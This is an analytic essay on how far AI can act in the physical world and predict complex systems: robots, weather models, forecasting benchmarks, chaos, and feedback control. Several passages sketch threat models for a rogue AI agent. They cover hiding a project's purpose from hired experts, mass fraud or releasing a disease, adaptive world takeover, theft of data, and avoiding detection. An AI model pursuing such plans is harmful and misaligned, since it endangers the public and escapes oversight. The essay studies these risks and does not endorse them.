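A capable robot would let an agent do physical work without recruiting anyone, but most existing robots work in places built for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024. Many of these repeat the same movements on parts that always arrive in the same position, so they could not run an errand in an unfamiliar building.

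Self-driving cars are the most successful robots outside such settings. Waymo provided more than 14 million rides in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars operate in areas Waymo has mapped in detail, and human staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck.

Robots that handle objects in ordinary homes were much less capable at that time. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person wearing a headset controlled it remotely. Newer robots may well do better, but companies usually demonstrate them on tasks and in rooms they choose, so no single success rate describes how the robots would perform elsewhere.

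Reliability matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot's mistakes can break things or leave it stuck. A robot that makes six movements a minute and one serious mistake in every hundred movements would need help about every 17 minutes. In a warehouse, somebody can walk over and fix the problem, but an unowned agent would have to hire a person to stand by. For most jobs, it would be simpler to hire that person to do the work instead.

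### Slow learning and borrowed skills

Robots and laboratories illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will learn slowly in the real world because mistakes there can have serious consequences. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours because its mistakes had almost no consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people.

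GPT-5's 36,000 laboratory experiments in six months come to about eight an hour, while AlphaZero played almost five million games an hour. Automation can clearly speed up learning when trials are small, safe and easy to measure, but even then it is far slower than learning from a game.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations have their own tacit knowledge. A new employee has to find out who really makes the decisions and which rules people ignore, and an AI system would often have to learn such things separately in each organisation. Firms may also refuse to share the data the system would need.

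Part of this argument depends on people being careful. Car companies tested slowly because they cared about crashes and would be held responsible for them. An agent indifferent to safety could take more risks, but crashes also destroy equipment and bring the police, so recklessness would speed up its learning only until somebody stopped it.

The better reply to the argument from slow learning is that an agent can hire people who already have the skills it needs. It can hire a driver to take a parcel across town instead of waiting for a self-driving car, or a trained technician to do laboratory work. This weakens the argument wherever the agent can find such people, but not for technologies that nobody has yet made to work, because no one it could hire has already done the experiments.

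Skilled people also tend to understand what they are working on. A virologist is much more likely to recognise a dangerous experiment than a courier is to know what is inside a sealed box. The agent could show its experts only parts of the project, but they would then be less able to spot mistakes, and the agent would have to combine the parts itself. An agent working inside a drug company or a government could get expert help more easily than an agent with no owner, because the organisation could offer a believable reason for the whole project.

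## How well AI predicts complex systems

An AI agent with money and willing workers could still fail because it misjudged how a market, an organism or a government would respond. The best evidence that AI can predict complex systems comes from weather forecasting, where it now matches the leading physics-based methods on many measures and sometimes outperforms them.

### How a learned simulator works

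A conventional weather forecast uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Developers train a learned simulator on past data to predict a system's next state, without writing those laws into it. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting point.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours from now based on its state now and six hours ago, including the temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights over more than a million points around the globe. It then feeds that prediction back in to predict the following six hours, and forty rounds give a ten-day forecast. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on weather records from 1979 to 2017, repeatedly adjusting the model to bring its predictions closer to what had happened.

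After the first round, the model is working from slightly wrong input, so its errors accumulate. Suppose that each step adds a new error of size d and multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps, the total error is

d × (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

If a model adds the same error at each step and old errors grow by 5 per cent a step, the total error after 40 steps is about 121 times the error added in one step, compared with 40 times if the errors simply added up. A better model adds less error at each step but can reduce the growth rate much less, because that rate largely reflects how the atmosphere amplifies small differences.

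GraphCast's developers trained it on chains of up to 12 steps, so that it learned to handle errors in its own earlier predictions. This training also blurred its forecasts, because when a storm's position next week is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest average error is a broad, weak storm spread over all the likely places. Newer systems avoid much of this blurring by producing an ensemble, a set of separate forecasts that each show a sharp storm in one plausible place.

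### AI in daily weather forecasting

In tests on past weather, the AI model GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip, while ECMWF's forecast needed a supercomputer. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

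Weather agencies adopted the method quickly. ECMWF and NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting, both began running their own AI models operationally in 2025. The table gives the agencies' own comparisons of these models with their physics-based systems.

| AI system | In operation since | Accuracy | Resources per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS Single | February 2025 | Up to 20% better on some measures | About a thousandth of the energy |
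| ECMWF's AIFS ENS (ensemble) | July 2025 | Up to 20% better on some measures | About a thousandth of the energy |
| NOAA's AIGFS | December 2025 | Better long-range hurricane tracks, worse hurricane intensity | 0.3% of the computing |
| NOAA's AIGEFS (ensemble) | December 2025 | Equally useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead | 9% of the computing |

The 20 per cent figure is the best result among many measures, and the savings don't account for training. Both agencies kept their physics-based models. NOAA found that an ensemble combining the two kinds of forecast did better than either alone.

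AI models predict weather less accurately when it falls outside the range of their training data. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast and other AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model was consistently more accurate. The AI models tended to predict less extreme weather than occurred, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

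In another 2025 experiment, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The model then badly underestimated the strongest storms. It did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from storms in other regions. A learned simulator may therefore need examples of similar events in its training data, but they can come from other places.

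These AI models also depend on physics-based modelling. Their main training record, ERA5, combines observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps, and the operational systems start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that agencies produce in much the same way. Weather forecasting therefore shows that AI can predict a complex system very well after people have spent decades measuring and modelling it. This refutes the general claim that AI cannot predict complex systems, but it is weaker evidence about systems that nobody has measured so thoroughly.

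### Proteins and epidemics

AI has also succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it directly from the sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition where the organisers kept the true structures secret, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

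AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, and the rules of folding don't change. It also predicts a final shape rather than a sequence of events, so it doesn't accumulate errors the way a weather model does.

Epidemics are much harder to predict. Data on infections arrive late and incomplete, new variants appear, and people change their behaviour when they hear that cases are rising. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, mostly from conventional models. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts made 20 weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead.

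AI can probably improve on this. In 2025, Google researchers used an AI system to write forecasting programs, and 14 of them beat the US public health agency's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions. But the programs were tested on past data, forecasting a few weeks ahead, for a disease that researchers had tracked for years. There would be far less data on a new disease.

### The prediction about world events

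Elections and wars provide even fewer comparable examples. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will forecast them little better than trained people do, because most of the remaining error is "irreducible", meaning that it comes from chance.

We can put this in terms of squared error, a common way to score forecasts. Suppose an event has probability p, given everything anyone could know beforehand, and a forecaster gives it probability q. The expected squared error is

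p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the lowest expected squared error any forecaster can achieve is 0.21. A forecaster who puts the chance at 60 per cent has an expected error of 0.22, so even a perfect AI would reduce that forecaster's error by less than 5 per cent.

Nobody can observe p, and its value depends on what counts as knowable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Its author works with the company behind the agent. A human forecaster might have treated those results as out of reach, so some error that looks like chance may come from insufficient research.

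Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a 2010 study of sports and cinema takings. In the study, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had errors only 3 to 6 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that forecasting is near its limit. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. Neither argument is strong evidence about geopolitics, so the tests of AI forecasters matter more.

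### Testing AI forecasters

ForecastBench is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems predict future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported the first results, in which the best models' forecasts were only about as good as the typical forecast from members of the public. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

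The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh them up. A test of the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The test doesn't establish that they are equally good.

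The human baseline in this comparison is weak. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although team discussion makes them more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in their reputation, but the objection is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies especially to teams, which this comparison leaves out.

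The questions don't fit the prediction very well either. Half are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, which suit an AI that can look up a lot of past data. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, but Good Judgment points out that they include a question about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

For these market questions, forecasters can also see the current market price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who copied it would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Answering 50 per cent to every question would score 50, and ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and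 68.1 with it. Much of the apparent skill of ordinary models on these questions therefore came from the crowd. Cassi and the superforecasters probably improved on the crowd forecast, though the evidence for either is modest.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better comparison, in which the ten best bots from each tournament and ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions. Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

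| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results don't establish which team was better. In the spring, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 shared questions and gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the difference between them, so either might have been somewhat better. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

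The most widely reported result came from the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the cup that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system alone in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The London start-up Mantic came second.

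Finishing first among hundreds of entrants takes some luck, and the ranking doesn't show the margin. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and they competed for a share of only $5,000. The scoring also rewarded entrants for staying close to the right answer for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at any hour. The questions ranged from a hantavirus outbreak to the price of oil. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) describes one about whether a new Shakira song would overtake an old one in the charts.

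The bots' progress over several years is harder to dismiss. Mantic's system came eighth in the summer of 2025. A competitor quoted in The News International's *British AI startup wins human vs AI competition* (2025) said the best bot the year before ranked about 300th.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, since no good test shows AI clearly ahead of a team of trained people. But we would see equal scores both if AI had reached the limit of predictability and if it were about to overtake people. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027. If the bot team stays near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models improve, the case for a limit will be much stronger. If it takes a clear lead, the prediction will probably have failed. There would still be some room for argument, because an AI could win partly by correcting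 small human errors in calibration, and Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for this. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

Even if the prediction is right, AI could still cause serious harm, since many people have done great damage without being able to forecast better than others. An agent that only equalled expert forecasters could also compare hundreds of plans for the price of one human forecast. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

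Forecasting skill might also earn an agent money. FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 of bets in prediction markets, or roughly $2,000 a month. That is less than the $2,800 a month in running costs from the earlier example, and the agent would need the $100,000 first. One of the developers behind Preseen, another start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in the history of the market he used, so we can infer little from it about what a typical agent would earn.

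### Why some systems are easier to predict

Weather models learn from decades of detailed records, the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, and forecasters can check their predictions every day. Proteins also offer plentiful data and stable rules, and laboratories keep determining new structures to test predictions against. AI forecasters have caught up with people at predicting world events, even though these offer much less data, stability and feedback. The AI forecasters start from language models trained on a great deal of writing about history, and human forecasters face the same shortage of data.

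Developers have partly solved the problem of slow feedback by testing bots on past events. They give a bot only the information available on some earlier date, score its forecast, change its instructions and try again. This is a little like the self-play that Fodor thought impossible in research. The method is error-prone because information about the outcome can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for doubting several claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

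Replaying the past helps less when the future is distant or unlike the past. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely respiratory infections in the United States were to halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but nobody can score that forecast for years. AI progress is itself an example of unstable dynamics. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, perhaps because starting from historical rates works badly when the rate is changing.

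### Forecasting the effect of an action

Most of these tests measure passive forecasts, which predict how a system will behave if the forecaster leaves it alone. An agent choosing a plan has to predict what will happen if it intervenes, and relying on an accurate passive forecast can lead it to the wrong prediction.

Alexander's example is whether a party's victory harms the economy. Suppose the economy is bad half the time. The opposition wins 80 per cent of elections held in bad times and 20 per cent of those held in good times. Next year's economy will be bad with a probability of 70 per cent if it is bad now, and 20 per cent if it is good now, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy next year is then

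after an opposition win: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60 per cent

after an opposition loss: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30 per cent

Both forecasts are correct, but an agent couldn't damage the economy by rigging the election, because the opposition's victory only indicates a bad economy and doesn't cause it. The chance of a bad economy would be 45 per cent whichever side the agent helped.

An AI could correct for this by making separate forecasts for good and bad times. Ten yes-or-no background factors have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which an AI could work through quickly, though a person would find it tedious. The correction works only if the list includes the factors that matter and the AI can forecast each combination well. The second condition is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional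 questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts still thought AI was behind superforecasters on such questions. They are now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI models also get some predictions wrong in biology. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters found that AlphaFold 2 predicted the normal shape for proteins with mutations known to disrupt that shape. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models that predict how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. None did better than very simple methods, such as predicting the effect of altering two genes by adding up the effects of altering each one. Newer models may do better, especially if laboratories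 supply more experimental data to train them.

Some learned simulators can predict the effects of interventions. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam artificially heated part of the tropics in an AI weather model, and the simulated atmosphere responded in a way largely consistent with physics. The model had presumably seen enough natural variation to learn the effects of heating. Human societies are harder to predict because people may notice an intervention and respond to it deliberately. An agent needs only a passive forecast to profit from a falling share price, but to make the price fall, it has to predict how other traders will react to its sales. Those traders may start buying once they work out what it is doing.

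## What chaos puts beyond prediction, and whether it matters

AI forecasters will probably keep improving, but chaos may limit how far ahead any forecaster, however intelligent, can predict some systems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that this limits even a superintelligence, meaning a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. If that is right, neither money nor intelligence would make detailed predictions beyond that limit possible.

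### Why foresight grows so slowly

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a system with a small error e₀, and the error multiplies by a factor g at each step. After n steps, the error is

e₀ × gⁿ

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some size E, the number of useful steps is

n = ln(E / e₀) / ln g

The number of steps a forecaster can predict therefore grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. To predict one more step, the forecaster has to measure g times more precisely. More computing power doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that the forecaster knows the rules perfectly and calculates without error.

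Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the disks are at least L = 5 cm apart. Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave it in slightly different directions, at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the next disk, the gap between them is at least

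L × 2d/R = 5d

So g is about 5, and twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) becomes about 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. The forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would make it possible to predict about three bounces ahead. A camera a thousand times more precise would add only ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 bounces.

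Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. In theory, quantum uncertainty would let a player predict about 20 bounces of an 80-gram ball, but the player would have to place it to within a few millionths of an atom's width. The exact limit matters much less than how few bounces each improvement in precision adds.

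### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

Heninger and Johnson put the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, after which detailed simulations do worse than the location's historical averages. The more common figure is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They also cite newer simulations that suggest a limit of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

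If the errors in a forecast doubled every three days, a thousandfold better measurement would buy about ten doublings, or a month. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why the gain may be much smaller. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm do double about every three days, but errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. Better measurement removes the slow-growing errors and leaves the fast-growing ones. In Palmer's example, a forecast is good for 7 days, and halving the size of the smallest feature in the model adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

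7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

On this account, no improvement in measurement would extend the forecast past two weeks. In pinball, by contrast, every fivefold improvement makes one more bounce predictable, until quantum uncertainty sets a limit. When Palmer was writing, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a fixed limit on forecasts.

Experiments with AI weather models have reopened the question of whether large weather patterns can be predicted more than two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 and searched for small changes to the starting state that would have made them more accurate. The changes cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in the longest runs useful skill lasted 27.5 days. But they found the changes using the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do. When they gave the altered starting states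 to a different AI model, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, so some of the changes had probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. The experiment gives some reason to doubt a strict two-week limit, but nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in advance.

Ignoring the small scales can even help prediction. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models do well because their training data leave out the fastest and smallest motions. The models learn how these motions affect large weather patterns without picking up their rapid error growth. A version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that runs in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In a version with one-hour steps, small errors grew more like they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts were useful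 for only two days.

The same feature makes these models poor tools for planning a tiny intervention that would have a huge effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors. An agent that used one of them to test a small nudge to the atmosphere would be too confident about the result.

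### Chaos in the brain

The claim about human beings matters more for AI risk. In some stories, a superintelligence simulates a person's brain, tries out thousands of messages on the simulation and sends the one that works best. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that this would fail wherever the brain is chaotic, because even a copy as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

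There is good evidence of chaos in small groups of nerve cells. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites an experiment on guinea pig neurons in which uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The paper also shows that chaos can come and go. The retina responds in a regular pattern to slow flashes of light but chaotically to more than 15 flashes a second. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically but settles into a regular pattern when the animal recognises a smell.

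The clearest evidence of chaos in the whole brain comes from epileptic seizures, during which the uncertainty in a forecast doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a brain scan a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by three to five seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or only noise.

Even if the brain is chaotic, its behaviour may be predictable on a larger scale. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, describes a simulated network whose neurons fire irregularly from moment to moment, but whose average activity carries information about where an object is. Heninger and Johnson accept that people are predictable in many ways. Someone who has gone to the same office every weekday for years will probably go tomorrow, regardless of what any single neuron does.

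A persuader doesn't need to simulate a brain either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models changed opinions and raised donations with ordinary arguments. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could control a particular person precisely for months, but it gives us very little protection from fraud, flattery or blackmail. AI Impacts suggested studying the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not done so. Such a study would be a better guide to the limits of manipulation than recordings of neurons.

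### Planning without the details

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, humans shouldn't be able to plan either, yet they build bridges and run airlines. The argument from chaos therefore works only if people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, leaving a superintelligence little to discover. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to reconcile with most people's expectation that science will keep progressing.

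The first half of this reply is a little unfair to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that intelligence brings diminishing returns where chaos dominates. The second half is more persuasive, because AI has recently found patterns in protein folding and the weather that human scientists had not been able to use, so people had not exhausted those fields. There may be less left to find in forecasting elections and wars, because AI has so far only caught up with people there.

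Readers also disputed the inference that limits on prediction limit skill. One commenter on Heninger's post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, points out that the calculation describes a table with nobody playing. Heninger concedes on the AI Impacts blog that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Another commenter says they can play for days without losing a ball. A player who wanted only a high score could also open the machine and change the number.

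These replies show that a limit on prediction isn't automatically a limit on success. A capable planner can choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable details, if such a plan exists. Pinball players can rely on the ramps because a designer put them there, and not every goal will have such a convenient route. Avoiding chaos reduces a planner's options, though it may leave plenty of harmful ones.

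AI Impacts also discusses a more cautious argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson reply that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. They also doubt Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. So although Heninger and Johnson developed the argument from chaos, they don't think it would keep us safe.

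### Which plans chaos prevents

AI Impacts describes one plan that chaos does rule out. An AI confined to a computer says something that makes its listener speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that kill everyone. The AI would have to foresee the exact reactions of many people in turn, each also affected by the weather, the traffic and everyone else they met. Heninger and Johnson knew the story only by word of mouth, and they admit that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

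A plan with a much larger effect may need much less precision. Suppose an agent sends a fraudulent message to a million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling for it. The agent can't tell who will. But if they decide independently, it should expect 1,000 victims, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

The total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. A terrorist doesn't need to know which passengers will be on a train, and somebody who releases a disease doesn't need to know who will catch it.

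Averages are not always reliable. A newspaper warning could make all million people more careful at once, so their decisions would no longer be independent. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably. An agent that wanted only to cause damage could often tolerate this uncertainty, since it would still succeed with 300 victims.

Timing can also be flexible. An agent that needs a calm day at sea in June can prepare in advance and check the forecast three days ahead. It doesn't have to know in January which days will be calm.

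Taking lasting control of the world would be harder than causing damage, because many things would have to go right over several years, and no agent could calculate all of them beforehand. Chaos therefore rules out a takeover that follows a fixed plan, but not one by an agent that keeps adjusting its plan. Chaos also makes the attempt riskier for the agent, because an agent that has to keep watching and intervening is easier to detect than one that could act once and wait.

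### Missing data

Many forecasts fail for lack of information, even where chaos has little effect. AI Impacts gives earthquakes as an example. The slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may be chaotic, but errors in predicting it would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure conditions inside a fault well, and partly because rocks break far more quickly than the deep rock moves.

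A more intelligent forecaster can learn more from the same data, but the data limit how much. If half of 100 patients in a study develop a condition, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so reducing it to one point takes about 10,000. One reader of the pinball post imagined an AI improving such an estimate with blogs, shopping receipts and medical records. That would help if those sources contained the missing information, but thinking harder would not recover information that nobody had recorded.

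We often can't tell in advance where this limit lies. A coin toss looks like chance to a person, but a robot with a high-speed camera might be able to predict it. Another reader pointed out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing and making it may take a year or more. The design can be quick because earlier research supplied most of the data, but only trials can show whether the vaccine works.

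Missing data is usually a weaker barrier than chaos, because an agent can buy the data, steal it or run experiments. These take time or money and may attract attention. An agent inside a hospital or a power company would have a large advantage, because it might already have access to records that an outsider would have to steal.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can also make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. AI Impacts calls financial markets "anti-inductive" because once traders discover a pattern in prices, they trade on it until it disappears.

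A reaction doesn't always make accurate prediction impossible. Suppose a traffic service predicts what share of drivers will use a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy. If the service predicts a share q, the share that actually uses the bridge is 0.9 − 0.6q. A prediction of 90 per cent would be badly wrong, because only 36 per cent would then use it. But a service that understood the reaction could solve

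q = 0.9 − 0.6q

and correctly predict about 56 per cent. This fails if the reaction is abrupt. If every driver avoids the bridge when the prediction is above 50 per cent, and every driver uses it otherwise, any number the service publishes will be wrong.

An agent planning harm would keep its forecasts secret, so people could react only to what it did. They could still make themselves hard to predict. If a guard rolls a die each night to choose one of six patrol routes, no intruder, however intelligent, has more than a one in six chance of guessing the route. This gives good protection against a plan that works only if the guard takes one particular route, but very little against a plan that works for five of the six. It also gives little protection against an intruder that can watch the guard set off.

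## Steering a complex system and disrupting one

An intruder who watches a guard and changes course accordingly is using feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring its state and correcting it. A cyclist stays upright the same way, even though they can't predict every wobble. Feedback control can work for years in a system that nobody could forecast more than a few minutes ahead.

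### Correcting errors before they grow

Take a system in which errors grow fivefold at each step, as they do when a pinball bounces between disks. An agent that places an object to within 1 mm and then leaves it alone could be wrong after five steps by

1 mm × 5⁵ = 3,125 mm

or more than 3 m. Now suppose the agent measures the object's position to within 1 mm at every step and fully corrects the error it finds. About 1 mm of error remains each time, because the agent can't correct what it can't measure. That grows to 5 mm by the next step, when the agent corrects it again. The error stays near 5 mm whether the agent continues for five steps or five million. To do as well over five steps by prediction alone, the agent would have to place the object to within 0.0016 mm at the start.

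This works only if the agent measures often enough and responds quickly enough. If it measures every second step, the error reaches 25 mm, and if it measures every third step, the error reaches 125 mm. The error also reaches 25 mm if each correction relies on a measurement that is one step old.

The agent also needs a strong enough means of action. If U is the largest correction it can make in one step, it can reduce an error e only if

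5 × (e − U) < e, or e < 1.25 × U

With a maximum correction of 4 mm, the agent can keep an error of up to 5 mm from growing. Suppose a knock increases the error to 6 mm. The agent corrects it to 2 mm, which grows to 10 mm. It corrects that to 6 mm, which grows to 30 mm, and it has lost control. Greater intelligence would not help at that point, because the agent already knows what is wrong but can't make a large enough correction.

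### AI controllers in use

Some of the most demanding examples of AI control come from fusion research. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot gas, in a ring so that its atoms can fuse. A tall, narrow plasma drifts into the wall within milliseconds if nothing corrects it. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled the plasma in a real tokamak in Lausanne. The network took in 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils ten thousand times a second. A conventional controller started each plasma before the network took over, and this tokamak can sustain a plasma for only about three seconds.

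Feedback also works well with short forecasts. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues described an AI controller at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that predicted a common type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to avoid it. Such a short warning was useful because the controller could act within that time.

Cooling plants respond more slowly and tolerate errors better. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best ones within safety limits. Google said the energy saving rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues reported smaller savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from live trials at two commercial sites.

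The evidence from power grids is weaker. In 2020, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described an AI system they had installed in a control centre in Jiangsu, China. It received data from the grid every five minutes and took less than a second to work out adjustments that would keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. But the published results come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, so they are only weak evidence that AI could run a grid unsupervised.

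Google's safeguards are typical of how companies introduce such systems. Operators set the limits and can take back control at any time. The AI rejects actions if it is too uncertain about their effects, and the local control system checks each instruction before carrying it out. If the AI fails, the plant returns to its usual rules. A temperature limit blocks malicious instructions as well as mistaken ones, as long as the agent can't change the limit.

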